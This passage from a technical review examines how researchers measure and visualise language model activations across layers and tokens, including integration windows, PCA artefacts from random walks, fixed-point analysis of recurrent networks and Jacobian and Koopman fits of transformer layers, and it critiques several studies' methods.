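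They also built the filters into BERT, assigning a fifth of the units to each band, and trained it further. The resulting model had a topic accuracy of 51.0%, compared with 32.2% for an ordinary BERT given the same extra training. Its part-of-speech accuracy was lower, at 94.4% compared with 95.9%.

### Slow activations without a long memory

A unit's activation can change slowly even if earlier inputs have no influence on it. If a unit responds only to the current word but has high activation for any word about fishing, its activation will stay fairly high throughout a passage about fishing. Autocorrelation, the similarity of a signal to itself a short time earlier or later, therefore doesn't show by itself how long an input influences a unit. In *Causal Graph in Language Model Rediscovers Cortical Hierarchy in Human Narrative Processing* (2023), nearly all units had autocorrelation timescales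 below 2 tokens, but earlier words could still influence them for longer.

Single units may also mix several timescales. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that describes each state as a sum of a few features, each with its own direction. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how long the state's component along a feature's direction stays above its average after the feature becomes active. If that component averages 1 overall, 5 when the feature is active and 2 twenty tokens later, the persistence is (2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.25. In Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, persistence fell faster in text made by joining sentences from unrelated documents. Persistence therefore depends on continuity across a document, but the test does not separate memory from a topic that keeps coming up.

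Luo and colleagues then trained an autoencoder in which each feature has its own rate of decay. At each token, a feature keeps a fraction λ of its previous value and adds 1 − λ times its new activation. With λ = 0.9, a value halves in about 7 tokens, and with the maximum of 0.999 it takes about 690. Most features decayed quickly, and a small group decayed slowly. The slow features became active relatively often at punctuation and conjunctions, and their running values predicted a text's subject well. As with the filters, part of this memory comes from the analysis method rather than the language model.

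*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead reserves some features in advance for information that changes slowly. When Luo and colleagues tested that design, the reserved features were not clearly more persistent than the others.

### When one window is not enough

Using an average window assumes that distance matters in the same way throughout a text. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that the autocorrelation of activations differs between early and late positions. They also report that the states at the previous 500 tokens account for up to 80% of the variance in the current state. Some of that is expected by chance, since 500 random directions in a 2,000-dimensional space would account for about 25%. Measuring every layer at the same positions keeps position from distorting a comparison between layers.

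Attention causes a different problem because it can skip over most of the text. Suppose a unit responds only to the subject of the sentence, which is 3 words back in half the sentences and 30 words back in the rest. The average window has two half-height peaks, but no single sentence produces that shape. The convergence test can also stop too early. Once the complete states of a recurrent network match, they keep matching as long as the inputs do. In a transformer, the states may match at one word and differ again at a later one, because attention at the later word uses information from the part that was changed. Jaca and colleagues similarly conclude that one token's state contains mostly local information, and that the model's full state is spread over the whole context.

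A word can also keep influencing the output after the state at its own position no longer does. In *MicroLens* (2026), replacing the state at "Russia" with one from a prompt about Japan changed the model's answer from Moscow to Tokyo, but only up to layer 21. From layer 22 on, the answer stayed Moscow because the states at later tokens already contained the information. Replacing a word's state at a given layer can therefore miss influence that replacing the word itself would reveal.

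Windows also depend on the text. In Mamba, a recurrent language model, *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) reports 15 to 20% more influence for content words than for function words such as "the" in one of the larger versions. Sentence boundaries matter too. Skrill and Norman-Haignere joined five 12-word sentences, removed all punctuation and capital letters, and plotted the effect of each swapped word on each later position. In the later layers of GPT-2, a word's influence dropped where the next sentence began. The drop was somewhat smaller in natural paragraphs, where neighbouring sentences belong together. Plotting the position of the changed word separately from the position of the response can reveal boundary effects that averaging by distance would hide.

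## Plotting trajectories in a few dimensions

Measures such as the turning angle or the integration window reduce a trajectory to a few numbers. Many researchers also want to see its shape, but a state in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, so they project the states onto two or three directions and plot the result. What the plot shows depends largely on which directions they choose, and some of the most striking shapes also appear in random data.

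### Principal component analysis on pooled states

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that covers most of the remaining variation, and so on. To apply it to trajectories, analysts usually pool the states. With 1,000 texts and 33 states per text, they make a table X with 33,000 rows, one per state, and one column per unit. They subtract the mean row μ and split the result with a standard matrix operation, the singular value decomposition:

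X − μ = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns of V are the principal components. The diagonal entries of Σ, written σ_k, measure how widely the points spread along each one. Component k accounts for this share of the variance:

r_k = σ_k² / (σ_1² + σ_2² + …)

To draw a trajectory, the analyst takes the dot product of each centred state with the first two components and joins the points in layer order. PCA does not use that order, so shuffling the rows of X would give the same components.

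Pooling gives all the trajectories the same axes, but it gives large states more weight. If the states in late layers are ten times as long as those in early layers, and vary in proportion, they contribute 100 times as much variance. The components then mostly describe the late layers, and the early states appear as a small clump in the plot. Rescaling every state to the same length prevents this but hides how their length grows across layers. A separate PCA for each layer also prevents it, but then the layers no longer share axes.

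### Which mean to subtract

Suppose a network has two units and two layers. A sentence about a riverbank produces the states (0,1) and then (10,2), and a sentence about a financial bank produces (0,−1) and then (10,−2). Unit 1 rises from 0 to 10 for both sentences, and only unit 2 distinguishes the meanings. The principal components are the two units, and their shares of the variance depend on what the analyst subtracts from the states beforehand.

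| Subtracted before PCA | Share of unit 1 (common movement) | Share of unit 2 (meaning) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% | 5% |
| The overall mean | 91% | 9% |
| Each sentence's mean over layers | 99% | 1% |
| Each layer's mean over sentences | 0% | 100% |

If the analyst subtracts the overall mean, the first component covers 91% of the variance but contains nothing about the meaning of "bank". Subtracting this mean works well for studying the path that all inputs share. Subtracting each layer's mean removes that shared path, which makes it easier to see when inputs separate. Subtracting each sentence's mean shows whether inputs move in the same way from different starting points. If the analyst subtracts nothing, the first component tends to point from the origin towards the average state, and its share mostly reflects how far the states are from zero.

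A figure such as "91% of the variance" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the states were centred, how many texts were used and how many states came from each text. Reporting the share at each layer also helps, because a pooled figure can be high even if the components fit the early layers badly. Finding the components on some texts and computing the shares on others guards against components that fit only the texts used to find them.

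### Effective dimension

The effective dimension summarises how many directions the states use. One common definition is the participation ratio:

effective dimension = 1 / (r_1² + r_2² + …)

If n components have equal shares of the variance, the participation ratio equals n. With shares of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, it is 1/0.36, or about 2.8. Another definition of dimensionality counts the components needed to reach some share of the variance. For the same data, the count is three at a threshold of 85% and four at 95%, so results from different definitions are not comparable.

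The number of states also limits how many dimensions a trajectory can span, since n states span at most n − 1 dimensions after centring. A single depth trajectory through Llama 3.1 8B has 33 states, so it spans at most 32 of the 4,096 dimensions, whatever the network computes.

Both definitions count straight directions. A wire bent into a spiral is one-dimensional in the sense that a single number gives a position on it, but PCA needs three components to describe it. Dyer and Kording (2023) make a related point in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, using three data sets with identical principal components: an ordinary oval cloud, several separate clusters, and the outline of a dinosaur.

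### Random walks look like smooth curves

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, showed that PCA turns a random walk into a smooth curve when the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, even though each step is independent of the last. They were studying how a network's weights move during training, but the mathematics applies to any path.

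For a long walk, component k has a share of

r_k = 6 / (π² k²)

The first component covers 61% of the variance, the first two cover 76%, and the first four cover 87%. The participation ratio is exactly 2.5, even in a space with 10,000 dimensions. The position along component k follows a cosine wave that completes k/2 cycles and has an amplitude proportional to 1/k. The positions along the first two components are as follows.

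| Fraction of the walk completed | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1/4 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 3/4 | −0.71 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.5 |

The two components form an arc when plotted against each other. If the steps were layers, an analyst might conclude that one process advances steadily through the network while another peaks in the middle layers and then fades. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the results matched the predicted curves very closely. Adding a constant drift changes little, since the first component then follows the drift and the others behave as before. A strong pull back towards the centre changes the result more, because it spreads the variance more evenly.

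*The purposeful drunkard*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this warning to networks with a residual stream. Its author has seen plots of activations across layers with this arc, interpreted as one behaviour that grows with depth and another that peaks midway. One commenter warns against the opposite mistake of dismissing every such curve. The commenter reports that in systems that develop in stages, the turning point of the second component tends to fall near the middle of that development, but had not finished a proof.

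Simulated random walks with the same number of steps and the same step lengths as the trajectory are a more demanding comparison than permuted data. Shuffling whole states leaves the principal components unchanged, because PCA ignores the order of the states. Shuffling each unit's values separately across steps does change the components, but it also removes the continuity between neighbouring steps, so even a random walk would easily pass a test against such data.

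Some published criteria for low dimensionality are too easy to meet. *Latent Trajectory Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that generated text follows a path near a low-dimensional manifold, a smooth curved surface inside the full space. Its test is whether the leading components explain more than 85% of the trajectory variance, but the first four components of a long random walk already explain that much. *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models* (2026) makes the stronger claim that reasoning trajectories collapse spontaneously onto low-dimensional manifolds in every model it examined. To support either claim, the measured dimension should be lower than that of a comparable random walk, not just lower than the thousands of dimensions in the full space.

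The random-walk result describes a single path. A pooled PCA plot of many texts also shows an arc if each layer adds nearly the same vector to every text and the vectors from different layers are unrelated, because all the texts then follow nearly the same random walk. If 1,000 texts followed 1,000 unrelated random walks, pooled PCA would find no common curve. The arc is therefore evidence that the texts receive similar updates, but its shape doesn't indicate what those updates do.

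### Oscillations that are not in the data

Shinn found in 2023 that PCA can produce "phantom oscillations", and Dyer and Kording's article is a commentary on that work. If signals change smoothly, or if they are copies of one brief response shifted in time, the principal components look like waves even though no signal oscillates. PCA describes smooth data efficiently by combining slow and fast waves, much as Fourier analysis does.

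The same can happen with activations along a text. Suppose many units each respond only once to a change of topic, some right away and others several words later. A plot of the first few principal components against position could then show waves that look like a repeating rhythm, even though no unit repeats its response. A quick check is to look at the individual units. Another is to build artificial units with the same response shape and random delays, and see whether PCA produces the same waves.

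### Fernando and Guitchounts's study of Llama 3.1 8B

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, combined several of these methods to study the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded all 4,096 units before the attention and feed-forward parts of every layer, which gave 64 recording points. They used encyclopedia texts of 100 to 500 characters and saved the activations only at the last token. Most analyses covered about 1,000 texts.

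For each unit, the researchers computed the correlation across texts between its activations at neighbouring recording points. Correlations were already above 0.8 in the earliest layers and rose with depth. Activations also tended to keep their sign and grow. They found this continuity surprising because the coordinates are arbitrary, but the running sum alone would produce some of it. Attention changed the stream less than the feed-forward part did. The cosine similarity between neighbouring states increased with depth, and so did step length, most steeply in the last third of the network.

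Mutual information between neighbouring recording points fell sharply in the early layers, while the correlations were rising. Mutual information measures how much knowing one activation reduces the uncertainty about another, including through nonlinear relationships. For two normally distributed variables with correlation r, it is −½ ln(1 − r²), which is 0.51 at r = 0.8 and 1.16 at r = 0.95, so the two measures would usually rise together. Fernando and Guitchounts suggest that the network replaces complex nonlinear relationships with simpler linear ones.

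A problem with the calculation could also explain the fall. The printed formula adds up probability densities without multiplying each by the area it covers. With the same number of terms, doubling all the activations would cut the sum to a quarter, although the true mutual information would stay the same. Activations grow with depth, and that alone could make the measure fall. The researchers' code may include the missing factor, but rescaling each unit to the same spread before the calculation would show whether the growth in activations causes the fall.

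Fernando and Guitchounts also drew the trajectories in two dimensions, using PCA after subtracting the overall mean, and using an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input, here to two numbers, and then reconstruct it. In the autoencoder's plane, the average path curved at first and then straightened, with longer and longer jumps between layers. Both methods described the later layers better. They interpreted this as a fall in dimensionality with depth, but both methods pool all the layers and minimise squared error, so they favour the layers with the largest activations. A separate PCA at each layer would be a fairer test.

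The researchers describe the dynamics as remarkably low-dimensional and suggest that this may be because the task, processing ordinary encyclopedia text, is simple. They also report that preliminary results from Gemma 2 looked similar, but do not show the data.

### Do the units rotate?

Fernando and Guitchounts plotted each unit's activation against its rate of change across the recording points. The paths circled repeatedly, often in widening loops. To count the rotations, they added up the changes in the path's direction and divided by a full turn. Units averaged 10.74 rotations, compared with about zero after they shuffled the order of the layers 1,000 times for each unit. They describe the paths as similar to unstable periodic orbits. A periodic orbit is a path that returns to its starting state and then repeats, and it is unstable if nearby paths move away from it.

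The following objection is based on the paper's own formulas, not on a published critique. Any fluctuating quantity tends to trace clockwise loops when plotted on the horizontal axis with its rate of change on the vertical axis. The point moves right in the upper half of the plot, where the rate is positive and the quantity is increasing, and left in the lower half, where the rate is negative and the quantity is decreasing.

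When a unit's activation is plotted against its rate of change, the path can circle the origin without a mechanism that rotates. For example, a unit with activations 0, 1, 0, −1, 0 simply rises, falls and rises again. If the rate at each inner step is half the difference between the next value and the previous one, and the rate at each end is the change to or from its only neighbour, the rates are 1, 0, −1, 0, 1. The path therefore runs through (0,1), (1,0), (0,−1), (−1,0) and (0,1), which is once around the origin. The paper's formula counts three quarters of a turn, because four steps contain only three changes of direction. It also gives clockwise turns a negative sign, so the positive average in the paper presumably reflects a reversed sign.

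The shuffled controls came out near zero, but whether this answers the objection depends on how the shuffling was done. The paper does not say whether the researchers recalculated the rates after each shuffle. If they did, shuffling the example might give 0, 0, 1, −1, 0, with new rates of 0, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 1. This path also turns clockwise, by about 1.1 turns, which is more than the original. The average rotation of such controls would be far from zero.

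A result near zero makes more sense if the shuffle kept each activation's original rate of change and only reordered the finished points. The average is then zero for any data, because reversing any order gives another that turns just as far the other way. Such a control removes the link between a quantity and its own rate of change, and that link produces the turning.

A random walk is a better null model, and it rotates about as often as the real units. Suppose a unit's 63 changes are independent, normally distributed and similar in size. If we estimate the rate as above and ignore small effects at the two ends, the average turn between neighbouring steps is √2/8, or 0.177, of a full circle, which adds up to 11.0 rotations over 62 changes of direction. If the rate is instead the plain difference from one recording point to the next, the expected number is about 8 rotations. The updates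 in Llama are neither independent nor equal in size, so the closeness of 11.0 to 10.74 may be partly luck. But the count is not evidence that the units rotate more than a random walk would. The widening of the loops also has a simple explanation, since the updates grow with depth.

A direct test would be to randomize the sign of each unit's change at every layer while keeping its size, add up the changes to get new activations, recalculate the rates and count the rotations. The observed rotations would need a special explanation only if their number differed from those counts. Even then, "periodic orbit" would be a doubtful description of a path through layers that do not share weights.

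Neuroscientists have had a similar dispute. In 2012, Churchland and colleagues reported rotations in the activity of motor cortex while monkeys reached for targets, and interpreted them as a sign that the area works as a dynamical system. Others asked whether patterns across many neurons might simply follow from correlations across time, neurons and experimental conditions. Dyer and Kording add that jPCA, a method that looks for planes in which the data rotate, has found rotations where there were none. In both fields, a convincing null model keeps the simpler correlations and removes only the pattern being tested.

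### Moving a state to a new point

Fernando and Guitchounts also tested whether the network corrects a state that leaves its usual path. They laid a grid, typically 10 by 10, over the plane of the first two principal components. At a chosen layer, they replaced the state with one from a grid point and followed the new state through the remaining layers. They used a single prompt, "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that."

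States moved at layer 0 followed very different paths and often ended far from the normal one. States moved at layer 31 ended even further away, though they had almost no layers left in which to recover. States moved at layers 7, 15 and 23 recovered best, and their paths varied less and stayed closer to the original. According to the abstract, however, the attractor-like behaviour, in which nearby states move towards a particular state or path, occurs in the lower layers, and according to the discussion, self-correction is most robust there. The detailed results instead point to the middle of the network, with layer 7 at most a partial exception.

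The replacement changed more than the state's position in the plane. To convert two coordinates back to 4,096 activations, the researchers set every other direction to its average value, which erased most of the information specific to the prompt. Adding a displacement within the plane to the original state would have kept that information and tested the recovery more cleanly.

Apparent recovery can also be an effect of scale. Suppose two states are 10 units apart and the remaining layers add the same vector of length 200 to both. They are still 10 units apart at the end, but they seem to have merged on a plot scaled to fit the whole path. An attractor would shrink the gap, so the analyst should report the distance before and after. One prompt is also too few to show how disturbed states behave in general.

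### Modelling a whole bundle of trajectories

In *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2025) modelled what thousands of trajectories have in common. They cut Thoreau's *Walden* into 50-token passages and ran 3,000 to 14,000 of them through GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and a 1,024-dimensional residual stream. They saved the last token's state after each layer. The trajectories clustered tightly around a common path.

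Sarfati and colleagues computed separate axes for each layer, without subtracting a mean. They judged how many axes matter by the effect on the model's output rather than by the variance. After every layer, they kept only the state's components along the first K axes and compared the resulting next-word probabilities with the normal ones. With K = 256, the difference was about 10% of that between unrelated passages. They conclude that the trajectories are effectively 256-dimensional for predicting the next word, and that this 256-dimensional space turns gradually from layer to layer.

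That is far more than the two or three dimensions in which the bundle is visible. The exact number depends on how much error one accepts, and errors from 24 successive cuts can build up. Still, the result is a useful correction to plots of the leading components, because directions with little variance can strongly affect the output. Sarfati and colleagues suggest that the meaning of a passage may lie in its departures from the shared path, like unit 2 in the example of the two banks.

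They then predicted each state from an earlier one:

x(t + τ) = R(t + τ) Λ R(t)ᵀ x(t) + w

Here t is a layer and τ is the number of layers ahead. R(t)ᵀ expresses the state in the axes of layer t, Λ multiplies each coordinate by the ratio of the bundle's spread at the two layers, and R(t + τ) converts the result back using the later layer's axes. If a state has a coordinate of 3 along an axis whose spread doubles, the predicted coordinate is 6. The remainder w behaves like random noise with a mean of zero and a variance of 0.64 e^(0.18(t + τ)), which grows by about 20% per layer. It includes everything the rule leaves out, such as the influence of earlier tokens.

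The predicted and real bundles looked alike, and a linear classifier could hardly separate them, with accuracies of 46 to 61%. Much of this agreement comes from how the rule is defined. It takes its axes and stretches from the real bundle at the later layer, which gives the predicted bundle the same mean squared size in every direction. The errors for individual passages are more informative. Their variance depended on the layer being predicted but not on the starting layer. Taken literally, this means a prediction from one layer back was no more accurate than one from ten layers back, which suggests that the rule describes the bundle much better than it predicts any single passage.

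The control experiments are stronger than those in many studies of this kind. Sequences of random tokens also formed a bundle close to the one for *Walden*, so a common path does not depend on meaningful text. A linear classifier could still separate the two at every layer. The way the bundle moves depends on training. In an untrained network, the trajectories ran in nearly straight, parallel lines, and the noise did not follow the formula. When the researchers reset only layers 13 to 24, the trajectories stopped advancing at layer 12 and only spread out around that point.

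The same description worked for Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and two small Llama 3.2 models, with different constants. In Mistral and the Llama 3.2 models, however, the errors at the last layer were much larger than expected. Sarfati and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning caused this but did not test it.

*A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) similarly describes how a model's state changes from one sentence of its reasoning to the next as a regular drift plus random noise. The rule can switch between several regimes. Because equations in thousands of dimensions are impractical, the paper works in a smaller space that captures much of the variance. The GPT-2 result is a reason to check whether such a space also preserves the model's output.

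## Finding the rules by which activations change

Sarfati and colleagues' formula describes how a bundle of states moves, but not what that movement accomplishes. In a recurrent network, the weights define the rule by which states change, so the rule is already known. But it is hard to understand because a network of 1,000 units has about a million connections. Researchers therefore look for states around which the rule becomes simple.

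### Searching for fixed points

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, proposed to start from fixed points, because a small displacement from a fixed point changes almost linearly, and a single matrix can describe it. Let F(x) be the state that follows x while the input stays constant. The procedure looks for states that minimise

q(x) = ½ ‖F(x) − x‖²

This is half the squared distance that the state moves in one step, so it is zero only at a fixed point. (Their own examples run in continuous time, where q is half the squared speed.) The search has four steps:

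1. Run the trained network on its task and save the states it passes through.
2. Choose several hundred of them as starting points, since q can have many minima.
3. From each one, adjust the state, while leaving the weights alone, until q stops falling.
4. Remove duplicates, then calculate the Jacobian of F at each remaining point and find its eigenvalues.

An eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix multiplies displacements in one particular direction, its eigenvector.

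A network with one unit and the rule F(x) = tanh(2x) has three fixed points. From a start of 0.1, the activation settles at about 0.96, and from −0.1 it settles at about −0.96. These two end states could store a yes or a no. The third fixed point is at 0, and running the network will not reveal it because any small displacement from 0 roughly doubles at the next step. Minimising q does find this point, which separates the starting values that lead to one answer from those that lead to the other.

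In a network with more units, a fixed point can attract states along most directions and repel them along one or two. Sussillo and Barak call attention to these saddle points, which can collect states from a large region and send them to one of two destinations.

The search also finds slow points, where q is small but not zero. A network that has to remember something for 30 steps can use a slow point, because the state only has to stay nearly constant for that long. The task determines how slowly the state must move. A state that moves by 0.001 per step, for example, moves at most 0.1 in 100 steps.

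### Eigenvalues as time constants

If a displacement along an eigenvector has size 1, it has size |λ|^k after k steps, where λ is the eigenvalue. The time constant is the number of steps it takes to shrink to about 37% of its original size:

τ = −1 / ln|λ|

| Eigenvalue | Time constant in steps | Size left after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 35% |
| 0.98 | 49.5 | 82% |
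| 0.99 | 99.5 | 90% |

An eigenvalue of exactly 1 means the displacement lasts indefinitely, and one with magnitude above 1 means it grows. If the eigenvalue is complex, the displacement also rotates in a plane. Small errors in the eigenvalue matter a lot for long memories, because going from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles the time constant.

These time constants describe small displacements near one fixed point, with the input held constant. The timescales that Chien and colleagues measured by changing the start of a sentence also include the effects of the words that follow, so they may differ from these time constants.

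### Three small networks

Sussillo and Barak first trained a network of 1,000 units to remember three yes-or-no values. Brief pulses on three input lines set the values, and the network had to hold each one until its line received a new pulse. Their search from 600 starting states found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of the three values. Sixteen had a single unstable direction and lay between the stable points. The other two had four unstable directions each and no obvious use.

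To test whether the network uses a saddle to switch between two memories, the researchers varied the size of one input pulse from 0 to 1. As the pulse grew, the state came closer to the saddle before falling back. Once the pulse was large enough, the state crossed over and settled in the other memory. This experiment tests the saddle's role much better than a plot showing a saddle between the two memories.

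A second network, with 200 units, had to produce a sine wave at one of 51 frequencies, specified by a constant input. Each input created its own fixed point. The linear rule around that point had two unstable directions that formed a rotation, and the speed of this rotation closely matched the required frequency, even though the network's path ran far from the fixed point.

The third network had 100 units and had to output the average of the last two input pulses, so it needed to store two numbers. Its slow points formed a sheet. Displacements along the sheet hardly decayed, while displacements off it disappeared quickly. Sussillo and Barak replaced the network with a series of linear rules, always using the one from the nearest slow point, and compared the results with the original network's after a single pulse. The linear rules were a good approximation, but they were noticeably better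 at storing the new value (mean squared error 0.0067) than at moving the previous value into the older slot (0.074).

They chose simple tasks on purpose and left open whether the method would work on harder ones.

### How a recurrent network stores a running evaluation

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied the method to language in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*. They trained recurrent networks to classify reviews as positive or negative, found fixed points and linearised around them. The fixed points lay approximately along a line. Displacements from each fixed point lasted for a long time along the line but died away quickly in most other directions.

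Such a line can store a quantity because the state can rest anywhere on it. A positive word pushes the state one way along the line, a negative word the other way, and a neutral word leaves it roughly where it is. Suppose "delicious" adds 2 and "slow" subtracts 1. After "The food was delicious but the service was slow", the state is at +1, and the output layer can classify the review by which side of the middle the state is on. A network with one stable fixed point would lose this total, since the state would drift back to the same place after every review. Two stable points, as in the tanh example, could store whether the review is positive or negative so far, but not how strongly.

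The eigenvalue along the line determines how much the early words of a long review count. With an eigenvalue of 0.98, a push along the line still has 36% of its original size after 50 words, while with 0.5 almost nothing would remain after ten. The researchers found the same arrangement in several types of recurrent network, including LSTMs, and on several sets of reviews, so it does not seem to depend on one network design.

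A plain sum cannot explain everything such a network might do. If "not" counted as neutral, for example, "not good" and "good" would have nearly the same sum. A network that handles negation must respond to "good" differently after "not", and the directions that decay within a few words are a sensible place to look for that difference.

### Why the search fails on an ordinary transformer

Each transformer layer has its own weights, so a state that layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B leaves unchanged would normally change at layer 11.

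For the same reason, eigenvalues no longer give time constants. Suppose one layer doubles displacements in unit 1 and shrinks those in unit 2 to a tenth, while the next layer does the opposite. Each layer has an eigenvalue of 2, which would mean rapid growth in a recurrent network, but the two layers together shrink both displacements to a fifth of their original size.

During text generation, the model applies the same rule in every round, but its full state includes the whole context, which gets longer with each token. Researchers have therefore used other descriptions in place of fixed points. The most direct is the Jacobian of each layer.

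### The Jacobian of each layer

In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts calculated Jacobians for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, using the last token of each of 1,000 encyclopedia passages. They also had two earlier versions of OLMo, one from partway through training and one from before it started, which helps separate the effects of training from those of the architecture.

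The Jacobian of a layer is

J_l = I + R_l

where I is the identity matrix, which comes from the addition step and copies every displacement unchanged. R_l is the effect of a small displacement on what the layer adds.

About 98% of the eigenvalues of the average Jacobians were complex in every model and at every layer, and Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that transformers pass information through rotations at every depth. This share is not evidence that the network learned a rotation, because a random matrix has a similar share. By a standard result, a random matrix with 4,096 rows has about 51 real eigenvalues on average, so around 99% are complex, and adding the identity does not change that.

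Their results on non-normality are more informative. A matrix is normal if its eigenvectors are at right angles. When they are not, displacements can grow for a while even though every eigenvalue is below 1. For example, suppose a rule turns (a, b) into (0.5a + 4b, 0.5b). Both eigenvalues are 0.5, but a state that starts at (0, 1) goes to (4, 0.5), then (4, 0.25), then (3, 0.13), so it grows about fourfold before it shrinks.

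The researchers compared the 64 input directions that a layer stretches most with the 64 output directions it maps them to. The overlap is 1 for a symmetric matrix, which only stretches along fixed axes, and about 0.016 for unrelated directions. In Llama, the overlap rose from 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29, which the researchers describe as a change from rotation to near symmetry.

Much of that change comes from the addition step, which contributes the identity matrix to the Jacobian. The identity is perfectly symmetric, and its share of the Jacobian grows with depth. After the researchers removed it, the overlap stayed below about 0.20 at every layer, so the layers' own computation never becomes close to symmetric. This suggests that the identity explains much of the change, although the paper presents the result as ruling that out. Training also affects the overlap, lowering it from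 0.95 to 0.65 in OLMo's middle layers.

### How many directions survive all the layers

Multiplying the Jacobians of successive layers shows how a small displacement of the activations changes by the time it reaches the last layer. Fernando and Guitchounts summarised each product by its effective rank, which equals n if the product stretches n directions equally and removes the rest. The effective rank was about 436 for Llama's last layer alone, 6.7 for all 32 of its layers together, and 5.9 for Gemma's 42 layers.

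In OLMo, training lowered the figure from about 326 to 42. The paper calls this a drop of two orders of magnitude, but it is about eightfold. The calculation kept at most 512 directions, so the true value for the untrained network may be higher.

Directions that the product stretches less still carry information, so a small effective rank does not mean that only seven features can pass through the network, contrary to what the paper suggests. Sarfati and colleagues needed about 256 directions per layer to preserve GPT-2's predictions. The Jacobian also describes only very small displacements, while the activations for two different words can start far apart.

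The way the researchers computed the Jacobians is a further limitation. They saved states from complete passages but then passed each state through its layer alone, so attention could not draw on the other tokens. The calculation is exact for a token processed in isolation, which is not how the model processed the original passage.

In another experiment, the researchers split each average Jacobian into a part that holds its eigenvalues and a part that makes it non-normal, changed the size of the second part, and multiplied the layers' matrices together again.

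| Model | Effective rank, non-normal part removed | Unchanged | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.4 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 314 | 55.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 39.3 | 5.9 | 1.6 |

Replacing the non-normal part with random numbers of the same total size raised Llama's figure to 216, so the narrowing depends on how that part is arranged and not only on its size. But the experiment changed only a linear model of the network, so it does not show that the running network's predictions depend on non-normality.

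Finally, the researchers grouped units whose activations rise and fall together across texts, and asked whether units linked to several groups had a larger effect on the next layer. In OLMo, this held at none of the 32 layers before training, at 14 partway through, and at 24 by the end. In Gemma, such units had a smaller effect at 13 of 42 layers and a larger one at only 4.

### Fitting one linear rule to all the layers

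A Jacobian describes small changes around one state. Another option is to collect many pairs of successive states and find the matrix A that best predicts the second from the first:

h(l+1) ≈ A h(l)

Dynamic mode decomposition goes back to 1931, when Bernard Koopman showed that a linear rule can describe a nonlinear system when applied to suitable functions of the state instead of the state itself. This may require infinitely many functions, so in practice analysts choose a limited set, often just the activations.

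The fitted matrix can differ a lot from the Jacobian. Suppose a layer squares a single activation, and the data contain the values 1, 2 and 3, which become 1, 4 and 9. The least-squares multiplier is 36/14, or about 2.6, but at an activation of 2, a small change grows by a factor of 4. So a rule that summarises the observed states well can be a poor guide to what happens when someone alters one.

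In *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, Kayal and Dashti (2026) fitted such matrices to four Qwen2.5 models and three Llama models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts were 100 exam questions from each of 57 subjects in MMLU, a standard test of knowledge. For each subject, they used a single matrix to describe the steps between all the layers.

In Qwen2.5-3B, the predicted state was off by an average of 18.4% of the true state's length. Kayal and Dashti call the path through the layers near-linear. They also tested a prediction of no change, because successive states in a residual stream are similar anyway. On the five subjects for which they made this comparison, the error was 24.5% when predicting no change and 19.0% when using the fitted matrix. The matrix captures something about the layers, but most of the apparent accuracy comes from the step that adds each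 layer's output to the previous state.

The share of variance explained makes the fit look better than these errors do. The paper computes it as 1 minus the squared error, which gives about 0.99 for most of the middle layers. The same formula gives 0.96 for the fitted matrix and 0.94 for assuming no change when applied to the average errors on the five subjects.

The matrix explained none of the variance at the first step, from the embeddings to layer 1, and 73% at the last step. Kayal and Dashti infer that the network is strongly nonlinear at both ends, but this does not follow, because all the layers share one matrix. Even if the first layer applied a perfectly linear rule, the shared matrix would fail there if that rule differed from those of the other layers. Large states also dominate a least-squares fit, which further worsens the fit at the early layers. Fitting each layer separately,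 as *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear* does, would show whether a layer follows a different linear rule or a nonlinear one.

A comparison with a nonlinear method does not settle the question either. Its best version had an error of 64%, far worse than predicting no change, and its worst had an error of more than 1,000%. These errors are better evidence of a poor choice of nonlinear functions than of a linear network.

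### What the fitted rule reveals about a subject

Kayal and Dashti then took the eigenvectors of each subject's matrix, called its modes, and kept the 50 that contribute most. They compared subjects by the angles between the spaces that these modes span. In Qwen2.5-3B, 72% of subjects had a nearest neighbour from the same broad category, such as the humanities, compared with 24% by chance. When they split each subject's questions in half, the space from one half was closest to the space from the other half of the same subject 97% of the time. The other six models gave similar results.

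Econometrics and computer security were less obvious neighbours of machine learning. The researchers suggest that the model applies a shared kind of quantitative reasoning to them, but shared vocabulary or notation could also explain this.

It is also doubtful that these results depend on how the states change. When Kayal and Dashti kept all 100 modes, the subjects grouped just as well as with 50. But all the modes together span the same space whatever their eigenvalues, so that comparison does not measure how fast anything grows or shrinks. They acknowledge that they did not test simpler summaries, such as a subject's average state, and that these might work as well. They made no interventions.

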